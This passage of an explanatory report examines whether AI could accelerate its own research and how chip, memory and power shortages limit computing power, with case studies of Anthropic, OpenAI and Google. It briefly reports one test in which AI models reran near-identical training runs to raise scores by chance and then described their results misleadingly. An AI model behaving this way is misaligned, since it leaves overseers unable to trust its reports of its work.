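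Forethought accepts that experiments are necessary but argues that compute is the wrong thing to hold fixed. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can train twice as many models of a given ability on the same chips, so the number of experiments grows along with the number of AI researchers. A sceptic can reply that the company also uses the better algorithms to train a more capable final model, so if useful experiments have to be, say, 1 per cent of the size of the largest training run, it can still run only as many as before.

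Forethought answers that the past ten years contradict the claim that algorithmic progress depends on experiments near the size of the largest training runs. Those runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of experiments near that size fell sharply, yet algorithms kept improving at about the same rate. Two other factors weaken this evidence, since either could have hidden a slowdown caused by too few large experiments. Other estimates put staff growth at leading companies at two- to threefold a year in the early 2020s, and part of the measured progress came from using the transformer at ever larger scale.

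Forethought cites a hypothesis of the economist Chad Jones against the second step. In the short run, a factory that adds many workers but no machines leaves some of them idle. Over longer periods, companies invent ways of working that suit the new mix of workers and machines, and the measured elasticity is closer to 1. Fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks instead of decades. But they would presumably need experiments to learn which new ways of working succeed, so a lack of compute might limit the reorganisation too.

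The third step is the weakest. Studies of manufacturing typically cover changes of about twofold in workers per machine, whereas a software-only acceleration would involve changes of a thousandfold or more. They also measure the effect of more workers, but not of smarter or faster ones. Forethought reports that eight AI researchers gave a median guess of sixfold when asked how much faster a company would progress if its whole research staff became as good as its best member. That is slightly more than 5.7, the most that unlimited labour could achieve at an elasticity of 0.71 with equal weights. If the guess is even roughly right, the elasticity is probably higher for AI research than for manufacturing.

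Forethought also finds a ceiling of about sixfold hard to believe. Unlimited researchers could tune every piece of code, design better experiments, and stop unpromising ones early. They would also need only one route to work, such as learning from small experiments, collecting better data, or improving the software that surrounds a model. These are judgements, though, and other researchers' judgements support Epoch AI. In Forethought's interview study *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most of the AI researchers interviewed said the main constraint on faster progress was how long experiments take to run.

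Forethought concludes that σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, is most likely between 0.83 and 1, and that in this range a lack of compute would hardly matter until labour had grown about 100,000-fold. Its own formula suggests that the effect would come sooner. With a thousand times the labour, output rises 32-fold if σ is 1 but only 10-fold if σ is 0.83, so a lack of compute would already have removed two-thirds of the gain. Forethought puts the probability that better software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year at 10 to 40 per cent.

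Neither side disputes the fourth step, and Whitfill and Wu's model combines it with the elasticity, σ. If σ is below 1, growth can become explosive only if each improvement makes the next one so much easier to find that a fixed number of human researchers would also cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, an explosion is possible under much weaker conditions. But a ceiling does not rule out a large temporary speed-up, since a company that progressed five times as fast for a year would make as much progress in that year as it previously would have in five.

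Besides limited compute, another possible obstacle is the limit on how much research can proceed in parallel. A July 2026 report from Epoch AI argues that this limit could delay a runaway acceleration even after AI systems do all of the work. As in Amdahl's law, adding researchers cannot shorten a chain of experiments in which each one depends on the result of the last.

### How strong the feedback loop is now

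Cunningham and colleagues avoid estimating σ directly. They ask whether the loop from better AI to better research and back is strong enough at present to keep speeding up by itself, with people and chips held constant. In their model, this happens when

return to research × research gain per unit of capability × capability gain from better algorithms > 1

The first and third terms come from existing data. The first, the return to research, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the ratio is about 1. The third term is about 6.5, which means that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks.

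The middle term therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold if switching to it raised Anthropic's research output by 15 per cent.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start with a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. They assume that the gain was close to nothing in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9 per cent a point. At that rate, tripling algorithmic efficiency would raise research effort about 1.9-fold, but research effort would have to triple to maintain the pace of progress, so the feedback loop would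 weaken with each round.

The 9 per cent is probably too high for the period it covers, because people tend to overestimate such gains and because faster engineers do not speed up the experiments they are waiting for. A survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over the same 16 points, that would be only 2 to 4 per cent a point. But newer models seem to bring larger gains than older ones, so the current figure may be higher than the average. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

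The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when every kind of improvement is counted. Using that estimate and changing nothing else would lower the threshold from 15 to about 7 per cent, below the estimated 9 per cent. If research effort is also growing faster than threefold a year, as the surge in coding agents suggests, the threshold would rise again. The conclusion that the loop does not yet sustain itself is plausible, but better data could easily reverse it. Naam is more sceptical, and estimates in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

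Compute enters this calculation through company budgets. If companies spend their money well, the research gain per unit of capability equals the value of an extra point of capability, compared with running more copies of the same model, multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. The first number was estimated from older data at 0.15 to 0.3, so the share would have to be at least about half for the product to reach 0.15. No company publishes that share, but it was presumably tiny in 2024, when nearly all of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and final training runs.

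If compute and labour are complements, labour's share would also tend to fall as AI researchers became plentiful. In the worked example, where the elasticity of substitution is 0.71, adding 1 per cent more labour at first raises output by 0.5 per cent, but by only 0.14 per cent after labour has grown a hundredfold. A loop strong enough to start an acceleration could thus weaken as the acceleration went on.

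Trends inside companies don't yet show which input matters more. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. Researchers had gained both better coding agents and more compute by then, so either could have caused the increase.

### How well AI systems use an experiment budget

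A researcher with good judgement needs fewer experiments to get the same result. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training text or adapting a finished model to a new purpose. An AI model or a human expert proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while one separate coding agent wrote and ran the code for all of them. Each attempt could use one H100 for up to 40 hours. At 40 per cent of peak speed, that is about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, somewhat more than the transformer's inventors reported using.

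Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared each model with the best human attempt on each task. If that attempt needed 40 GPU-hours to reach a score and the model needed 20, the model had a compute multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost per attempt. The best multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. Final scores improved more steadily, doubling every 14.6 months, so much of the recent acceleration comes from models reaching good results sooner.

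In the elasticity formula, a multiplier of 2.3 has the same effect as 2.3 times as much K. At an elasticity of 0.71, the multiplier would raise the ceiling from 5.7 to 13. Better judgement could therefore do more to overcome a shortage of compute than adding equally skilled researchers.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether extra thinking can replace compute. They kept Claude Opus 5.0 working while each experiment ran, until the model had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. It then got 1.38 times as much out of each GPU-hour, and the total cost rose by 53 per cent. But the uncertainty range was 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain.

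The tasks were easier than research at a large company, partly because each needed only one GPU and the models could check their progress quickly and reliably. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half. They also classified 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Most used existing recipes or combined existing parts, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the human experts' submissions did either, so 40 GPU-hours may be too little for anyone to invent something new.

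*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours, 75 times the TasteVal budget, to invent a better way to improve a language model after its main training. The test compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a human-designed method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI model had seen the paper that introduced this method, and neither had internet access.

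On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Its version also slowed training, and after correcting for this Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 per cent. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models used extra compute to repeat nearly identical training runs, which can raise the best score by chance without improving the method, and then described their results misleadingly.

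Newer models whose training data apparently included the human method still failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra did best, by rebuilding part of the method. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but stopped after several disappointing experiments. So even with the idea available, the models had trouble carrying it out. The test covers only one human method, so it is weak evidence about how often AI systems would fail at invention.

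Models came closer to human results on a task with a simple score. The AI company Prime Intellect had them look for ways to train a small language model in fewer steps. Training initially took 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 got down to 2,726 in 8.7 days, closing 82 per cent of the gap. No model produced a fundamentally new method.

Open-ended research gave the opposite result. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two agents that had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and compute to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' original authors rejected both agents' work. Each agent dropped its most ambitious aims within a day, partly on the basis of poor data. Each also left more than half of its model-use budget unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have helped either agent.

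## Why computing power cannot be expanded at will

Many limits on AI research would ease if companies had more compute, and the largest companies have the money to buy it. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from a Washington think tank that favours tight controls on chip exports to China, puts the planned 2026 capital spending of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle at almost $700 billion, most of it for AI. But factories can't make AI chips as fast as these companies want to buy them. Making a usable AI chip takes several steps, and a few companies control most of these steps. The step with the least capacity limits how many chips can be made.

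### Design, wafers and packaging

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most AI chips. Designing a new chip is slow, but this rarely limits the supply of chips, because a factory can use a finished design for any number of them.

Nearly all of these designs go to TSMC, which makes roughly 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips. (Huawei uses a separate supply chain because of American export controls.) In factories called fabs, TSMC prints the circuits on silicon discs called wafers, then cuts the wafers into dies, the pieces that do the calculating. The most advanced fabs need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, and clean rooms, because a single speck of dust can ruin a chip. CNAS reports that a new fab takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer. Even when a fab has spare capacity, an order takes months. Epoch AI estimates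 that TSMC makes the dies about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships.

Until recently, AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used only about 11 per cent of the world's most advanced wafers in 2024 and 2025, while the rest went into phones, PCs and other products. Outbidding can't keep working for long. If the four companies doubled their use every year and total capacity stayed the same, their share would reach 88 per cent in 2028. Total capacity is growing, so the overall shortage will come somewhat later, but some production lines are already full. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines ran at about 70 per cent of capacity in early 2025, and at close to or above 100 per cent from late 2025, partly because TSMC delayed maintenance.

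Older AI chips compete with newer ones for the same manufacturing capacity. In March 2026, when regulatory uncertainty held up sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, Nvidia moved the TSMC capacity it had reserved for the H200 to its next generation, Vera Rubin.

The next step is packaging, in which TSMC places the dies and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) side by side on a thin layer of silicon that connects them. TSMC calls this process CoWoS, and it happens about eight weeks before the chip ships. TSMC could process 13,000 to 16,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Capacity grew nearly fivefold in two years, which is less time than a new fab usually takes to build.

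### The memory shortage

SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make almost all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They also make most of the ordinary DRAM, the working memory in phones, PCs and servers. The shortage has several causes that reinforce one another.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) uses three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM. Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of HBM, which takes as many wafers as the ordinary DRAM in 54 to 72 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. Each new generation of AI chips also has more memory. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from about half of the component cost of AI chips at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025.

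Memory manufacturers cut their investment in new fabs in 2023 and 2024, when they were losing money. They can no longer raise output much without building more fabs, because memory density, the amount of data that fits on a given area of silicon, has hardly improved in ten years.

Chinese buyers added to demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) until American export controls cut off most sales to China. Samsung shipped an estimated seven million stacks there in December 2024 alone, just before the controls took effect. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon soon took up the freed supply, and used nearly all of the world's HBM in the second half of 2025. Some DRAM prices rose more than 600 per cent that year.

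By October 2026, SK hynix reported that customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as it could supply. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026) reports that the company has signed long-term contracts with 14 major customers, covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Counting sales still under negotiation, its DRAM and HBM are "effectively sold out" through 2029.

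Some customers are stretching the supply of memory dies by ordering shorter stacks. Twenty-four dies make two stacks of 12 layers or three stacks of eight, so a chip designer who accepts eight layers can equip more chips with the same dies. Each chip then has less memory, unless the dies hold more. 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, a report on SK hynix's conference call, writes that the company expects denser dies to make up for much of the loss.

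### Servers, data centres and electricity

Finished chips go into servers, which also need ordinary DRAM, storage and CPUs, so the memory shortage affects this step too. Meta has extended the planned life of some older data centres because it can't buy new servers fast enough. CNAS expects CPUs to run short as well, since AI agents that browse the web or run programs rely on them heavily.

The servers then need a building and electricity. A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, but companies can build many at once, so construction time delays growth more than it caps it, provided companies order early enough.

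Electricity can be hard to get. The 3.4 million Nvidia Blackwell GPUs that buyers had acquired by the end of 2025 would draw about 5 gigawatts at 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the figure for xAI's Colossus. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* notes that a dollar spent on chips still requires about as much electricity as it did several years ago, so a company that doubles its spending on chips needs about twice as much additional power.

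### What was scarce in each year

| Step | Main suppliers | Time to add capacity | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | six months to two years for a new chip | not binding | not binding | not binding |
| Advanced wafers | TSMC | two to four years or more | busy, but AI firms could outbid others | nearly full by the end of the year | among the tightest |
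| Packaging | TSMC | capacity roughly doubled each year | the main limit on chip production late in the year | the main limit early in the year, then easing | tight but easing |
| HBM | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | several years for a new fab | tightening | the main limit for most of the year | among the tightest |
| Servers | server makers, with memory from the same three firms | depends on memory and CPUs | probably not binding | memory prices rising | short of memory |
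| Data centre and electricity | cloud companies and power suppliers | about two years for a gigawatt | the most common limit on installing chips | the same | still binding for some firms |

For 2024 and 2025, CNAS names electricity as the most common constraint, while Epoch AI names packaging and then memory. Their answers differ because Epoch AI looked only at chip production, while CNAS looked at everything a company needs to run more compute. The main constraint also differs between companies. In late 2025 Microsoft was still mainly concerned about energy, whereas OpenAI executives said in early 2026 that their main constraint had moved from power to chips.

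Epoch AI infers production limits from market shares. The four largest chip designers used over 90 per cent of the world's HBM and CoWoS capacity in 2025, so they could hardly get more by outbidding other buyers. This is good evidence that both were scarce, but it doesn't show which one limited production more at a given moment. Many of the figures behind the shares are estimates, because companies don't publish how many chips of each type they sell.

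In 2026 it is hard to tell whether wafers or memory is scarcer. In January TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, called his company's wafers the bottleneck, and in March OpenAI's chief operating officer named memory. The two may be about equally scarce, in which case expanding the supply of only one would soon leave the other as the limit.

Shortages at different steps also affect one another. CNAS notes that a company that expects to lack electricity will order fewer chips, because it couldn't run them. Chip manufacturers then see less demand and build less capacity. By the time the company finds the electricity, there aren't enough chips. This may partly explain why the bottleneck moved from power to chips.

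### Why suppliers expand cautiously

Chip manufacturers have lost money before by trusting a surge in orders. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, carmakers cancelled chip orders because they expected a slump. When demand recovered, manufacturers had already given the capacity to other customers, and carmakers could not finish cars worth tens of thousands of dollars because they lacked chips that cost a few dollars. By one estimate, the car industry lost $210 billion in revenue in 2021. Buyers then placed the same order with several suppliers to be sure of getting enough. The manufacturers expanded to meet these inflated orders and ended up with too much capacity.

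Memory has an even worse history of booms and busts. Demand can change within months, but a new fab takes years to build, so it often opens after the shortage has ended. CNAS counts more than 20 significant memory producers in the 1990s and only three today. Many of the others went bankrupt.

The three survivors and TSMC together spent less on new capacity in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and spending on AI chips was soaring. These cuts explain much of the shortage in 2026.

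Chipmakers hesitate to expand because they have to pay for most of a fab before they know how much demand there will be when it opens. Suppose a fab takes three years to build. If demand for wafers grows 60 per cent a year, it will be 4.1 times as high by then, but if it grows 20 per cent a year, it will be only 1.7 times as high. Wei has said that he is "very nervous" about whether AI demand is real and that expanding carelessly would be a disaster for TSMC. CNAS reports that TSMC also reserves capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even at lower prices.

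SK hynix is trying to limit the risk without turning down the business. According to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*, it will put up the shells of new fabs early, open their clean rooms in phases, and add machines only as demand requires. Its long-term contracts set a price range and require deposits, so customers lose money if they back out. These contracts are probably the best protection against duplicate orders. But the claim that customers want twice as much HBM as SK hynix can supply is partly based on requests that no contract covers, and some of these could be duplicates, as some orders were after the pandemic.

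Suppliers also earn a lot from scarcity. SK hynix (2026) reported an operating profit of 80 per cent of its revenue for the third quarter of 2026. Such profits would normally attract competitors, but a newcomer would need years to build a fab and master the manufacturing.

### How fast the world's stock of compute is growing

Even with these limits, the stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, Epoch AI estimates. By May 2026 it had reached about 20 million H100-equivalents, a unit that measures each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic relative to that of Nvidia's H100.

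Growth in the total stock of computing power is probably slowing. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate. Epoch AI found some signs of a further slowdown, but these were not statistically significant and could reflect a pause before sales of Nvidia's Rubin chips appear in the company's accounts.

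Epoch AI's sales estimates make it possible to work out roughly how much of the growth came from more chips and how much from better ones. Between the third quarters of 2022 and 2024, Nvidia's quarterly sales of AI chips changed as follows:

| | Third quarter of 2022 | Third quarter of 2024 | Growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | 221,000 | 1,066,000 | 4.8-fold | 2.2-fold |
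| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.33 | 0.78 | 2.3-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Total H100-equivalents | 74,000 | 832,000 | 11.3-fold | 3.4-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 65 per cent of this growth and better chips for 35 per cent. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65 per cent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while the combined computing power of the TPUs shipped doubled. On the same scale, more chips account for a similar share of that increase, about 72 per cent.

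The two contributions vary a lot from year to year. In the first year of the table, Nvidia replaced its A100 with the H100, and the average chip became 2.6 times as powerful. In the second year, average power per chip fell slightly because Nvidia sold many H20s, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, so all of the growth came from selling more chips.

Better chips do not free companies from the shortages either, because some of the improvement comes from putting more silicon and memory into each chip. The B300 has about twice as much memory as Nvidia's previous generation, so each B300 uses more of the scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

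### How many tokens the world's chips could produce

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text the available chips could generate. The estimate assumes that all the Blackwell GPUs Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, were running a single model, Kimi K2.6. This openly available model from Moonshot has a trillion weights but uses only about 32 billion of them for each token.

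The chips sit in racks of 72. A rack of the GB200 version has a peak speed of 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic, and its memory can deliver 576 terabytes a second. Epoch AI assumed that a user sends a prompt of 8,000 tokens and gets an answer of 1,000 tokens, and calculated the time for each stage as

time = the larger of (time to calculate) and (time to move data)

This is the roofline formula in terms of time instead of speed.

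To read the prompt, the rack does about 64 billion FLOP with the weights for each token, which takes about 0.7 milliseconds for 8,000 tokens. Comparing the tokens with one another raises the total to about 1 millisecond per user. Moving the data takes much less time, because the rack reads the weights only once for the whole prompt. At half a byte each, the weights take up 500 gigabytes, and reading them takes 0.9 milliseconds however many users there are.

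To write the answer, the rack has to read all 500 gigabytes again for every token, which takes 868 milliseconds for 1,000 tokens. Reading the running record of the text adds about 0.5 milliseconds per user over the whole answer. The arithmetic takes only 0.3 to 0.5 milliseconds per user (Epoch AI uses both figures).

With 100 users at once, the times are:

| | Calculating | Moving data |
|---|---|---|
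| Reading 100 prompts | 100 ms | 1 ms |
| Writing 100 answers | 30 to 50 ms | 918 ms |

Calculation speed therefore limits how fast the rack reads prompts, and memory bandwidth limits how fast it writes answers. Operators can overlap the two by using idle arithmetic units to read new prompts while the rack writes other answers. The total time is then the larger of the calculation time, which is 1.5 milliseconds per user, and the time spent moving data, which is 869 milliseconds plus 0.5 per user. The two are equal at about 869 users. The rack writes about 109,000 tokens a second at 100 users and about 667,000 at 869. Adding users beyond that point does not raise this rate and makes everyone wait longer.

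Epoch AI also accounted for speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass. The rack then reads the weights less often, which raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2 where memory is the limit.

Real systems fall well short of these figures. Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 test runs of a nearly identical model and found that the chips reached about 65 per cent of their peak calculation speed but only 30 per cent of their peak bandwidth. These results lowered its estimate from a little over 600,000 tokens a second per rack to about 400,000. The world's 27,000 GB200 racks could therefore generate about 10.8 billion tokens a second, and the newer GB300 racks bring the total to about 20 billion.

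Longer prompts reduce the total drastically:

| Length of prompt | Tokens written per second, worldwide |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

The answer is 1,000 tokens long in every case. Much of the difference arises because doubling the prompt's length quadruples the calculation needed to compare every token with every other.

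### Token supply and demand

Epoch AI estimated demand using several indirect measures. One was Google's report that it processed 1.2 billion tokens a second, a figure that probably includes prompts. If there were eight prompt tokens for each answer token, Google would be generating only about 130 million answer tokens a second, which the Blackwell chips could easily supply if prompts were short.

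The other estimate of demand is based on programmers, who use AI most heavily. There are about 30 million worldwide, and 47 per cent of developers in a 2025 survey used AI every day, which suggests about 14 million daily users. If each used as much as Meta's employees do, about a million written tokens a day, together they would need 200 million tokens a second. Apple reportedly allows some of its engineers a budget that would buy 25 million a day at Kimi's prices, and at that level the 14 million would need 4 billion a second. That is a fifth of what the chips could supply with short prompts, but eight times what they could supply with the longest ones.

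Epoch AI estimates that supply is growing 3.4-fold a year and demand roughly tenfold, so the ratio of demand to supply rises 2.9-fold a year. If all prompts were short, demand would overtake supply in about 18 months at the high estimate of demand (4 billion tokens a second) and in more than four years at the low estimate (200 million). If all prompts were very long, demand would overtake supply in about 10 months at the low estimate and would already far exceed supply at the high one. Epoch AI's conclusion that a shortage is "likely near" is therefore most convincing for AI agents, which typically work with long texts.

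Epoch AI lists several reasons for caution. Nobody outside the companies knows the size of the models behind the current token counts, and many may be much smaller than Kimi K2.6. Companies have changed their prices, which affects demand. Better methods let small models take over work that once needed large ones, but also make AI useful for more tasks, so they could either raise or lower demand.

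Some of the assumptions also bias the supply figure. Counting only Blackwell chips makes it too low, but assuming that they all serve users makes it too high, because AI developers use a lot of compute for research and training. Treating each request as a separate conversation is unrealistic for agents. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports that agents reuse most of their earlier text from one step to the next. Storing a record of that text saves a rack from processing it again but takes up scarce memory.

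The supply of tokens for agents may be growing faster than 3.4-fold a year, but even the recent 4.6-fold rise in chips' capacity to run agents is less than half the estimated growth in demand.

### When the shortage might ease

New capacity is on its way. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that TSMC will invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026 and expects to spend more between 2026 and 2028 than in the previous three years. 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, counts nearly 25 TSMC construction projects under way. The main additions that manufacturers have announced are:

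- **Late 2026:** SK hynix expects its M15X memory plant to reach full capacity. TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* (2026) cites a forecast that the shortfall in TSMC's packaging capacity will narrow from about 20 per cent early in the year to about 10 per cent by the end.
- **2027:** TSMC plans to start production at its second Arizona fab in the third quarter, and 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026) reports that it expects to more than double its 2-nanometre capacity that year.
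- **2028:** TSMC plans to open an additional 3-nanometre fab in Taiwan in the first half of the year, and to begin 3-nanometre production in Japan.

Forecasts of when supply will catch up differ by several years. In April 2026 Wei said TSMC would not be able to meet demand until 2027, though customers have already booked its 2-nanometre capacity through 2028. Epoch AI reported in May that the memory shortage would probably last through 2027. SK hynix expects it to last through 2030, because advanced memory is hard to make and fabs take a long time to build. SK hynix benefits when customers believe this and sign long contracts, but the contracts are evidence that many customers do believe it.

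More money would expand computing power only slowly. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK hynix's new production lines and even for the lithography machines, but the lines would still take time to build. According to Epoch AI, AI investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so speeding up compute growth would require dramatic changes in the economy.

Chips may become a tighter limit on computing power than electricity and buildings. SK hynix expects the largest cloud companies to raise their capital spending by more than 60 per cent in 2027 and to more than double the electricity capacity they have secured. If that is right, more of these companies will have room for chips they cannot get.

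A fall in demand could end the shortage much sooner. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the capital spending of the five largest cloud companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, so they would rely more on borrowing or savings. SK hynix's finance chief acknowledged that big customers are looking more closely at the returns on their projects, according to Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026). If these customers cut back just as the new fabs open, manufacturers would face another glut, and compute would become cheap for everyone else.

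## What scarce computing power stops or delays

When compute is scarce, buyers may face higher prices, limits on how much they can buy, or waits. A buyer with more money can pay a higher price, but money often does little to raise a limit or shorten a wait. Companies also drop products or change their rules for other reasons, so a shortage may only partly explain these decisions.

### Anthropic's usage limits

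Anthropic ran short of compute early in 2026 because demand grew faster than it had planned. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, puts the company's annualised revenue at $30 billion in April, more than triple the figure at the end of 2025. Companies have to order data-centre capacity long before they know how many customers they will have.

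On 26 March, Anthropic announced that subscribers would use up their five-hour allowances faster on weekdays between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time. Weekly allowances stayed the same. Anthropic said the change was meant to "manage growing demand" (TechRadar, *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours*, 2026). PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that about 7 per cent of users would reach limits they previously would not have. The change mostly moved work to quieter hours, which makes sense if chips run out only at the busiest times.

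Anthropic could spend billions on computing power, but it was clearly limited by how much other companies had to spare. In May, it rented all of Colossus 1 from Elon Musk's SpaceX, which gave it more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and over 300 megawatts of capacity. When Anthropic announced the deal, it also doubled the five-hour usage limits on paid plans for its coding agent, Claude Code, and stopped reducing those limits at peak hours for individual subscribers. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that the deal could be worth up to $45 billion. Anthropic had also asked Meta for capacity, but Meta decided against it for the time being.

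Anthropic could have raised its prices instead. Lennart Heim, who studies the supply of compute, says in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* that AI companies prefer limits because everybody can then still use the product. He adds that flat monthly fees make limits necessary, because someone who uses a chatbot ten times as much costs the company about ten times as much, whereas a heavy user of an office program costs its maker hardly more than a light one. Per-token prices even fell during the shortage. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, OpenAI made a fivefold cut in July and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20 per cent in September. Competition and cheaper ways of running models probably explain these cuts, since chips were getting more expensive.

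Compute was not the direct cause of everything that went wrong. Many users complained in March and April that Claude Code had become worse, and some suspected Anthropic of weakening it to save chips. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* denies this and blames three changes:

- On 4 March, engineers lowered the default amount of reasoning because long waits made the program seem frozen.
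- On 26 March, they began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later step, so Claude forgot why it was doing things.
- On 16 April, they told the model to write shorter messages, which made its code worse.

Anthropic had undone all three changes by 20 April. They were engineering mistakes, but two of them also reduced the work done for each answer. The deletion was meant to avoid processing old text again, but because of the bug, the stored record no longer matched the conversation. The system therefore had to process more text, and Anthropic believes this used up users' allowances faster.

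### The end of Sora

On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its app for making short AI videos, which had topped Apple's App Store the previous autumn. An OpenAI spokesperson told Engadget that the decision came "as we focus and compute demand grows" (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026). Tech Newsday's *OpenAI cuts Sora with $1M-a-day costs to free up resources* (2026) puts the app's operating costs at about $1 million a day. At the March rent of $2.35 an hour per H100, that would pay for about 18,000 chips, or 8 per cent of the number Anthropic later rented from SpaceX.

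Sora had other problems too. Its downloads had fallen 45 per cent by January, according to *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (Axios, 2026). *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* (Field, 2026) reports that Sora earned little for the compute it used and had fallen behind rival video models. AP (2026) mentions alarm in Hollywood and elsewhere. OpenAI also gave up a deal in which Disney would have invested $1 billion.

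Sora might well have closed anyway, since its use was falling and it brought in little income. The shortage made it harder to justify keeping the app open, because chips used to make videos were unavailable for coding agents and business customers. If chips had been plentiful, OpenAI could have run Sora at a loss while it looked for an audience, as technology companies have often done.

### Allocation disputes inside Google

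Google expected to spend up to $200 billion on capital investment in 2026, yet its researchers competed for chips. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, a pioneering AI researcher who had left to start his own company. Less than two years later, according to Hindustan Times, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI soon afterwards. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, sometimes overrode the formal process and moved compute to projects he thought important. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August, complained that long-term research got too little compute.

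These accounts come largely from unnamed people, and Shazeer may have had other reasons to leave. They suggest that Google was limited by the amount of computing power available, since it had the money. They also suggest that when computing power is short, even a rich company finds it easier to cut research with uncertain or distant results than products with customers.

Anthropic acknowledged in its draft share prospectus that safety research competes with model development for limited compute, money and researchers, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. In a sample week in July, the company gave safety 6 per cent of its compute for AI research and development. Outsiders cannot tell whether that share would be higher if Anthropic had more chips.

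### The price of a rented chip

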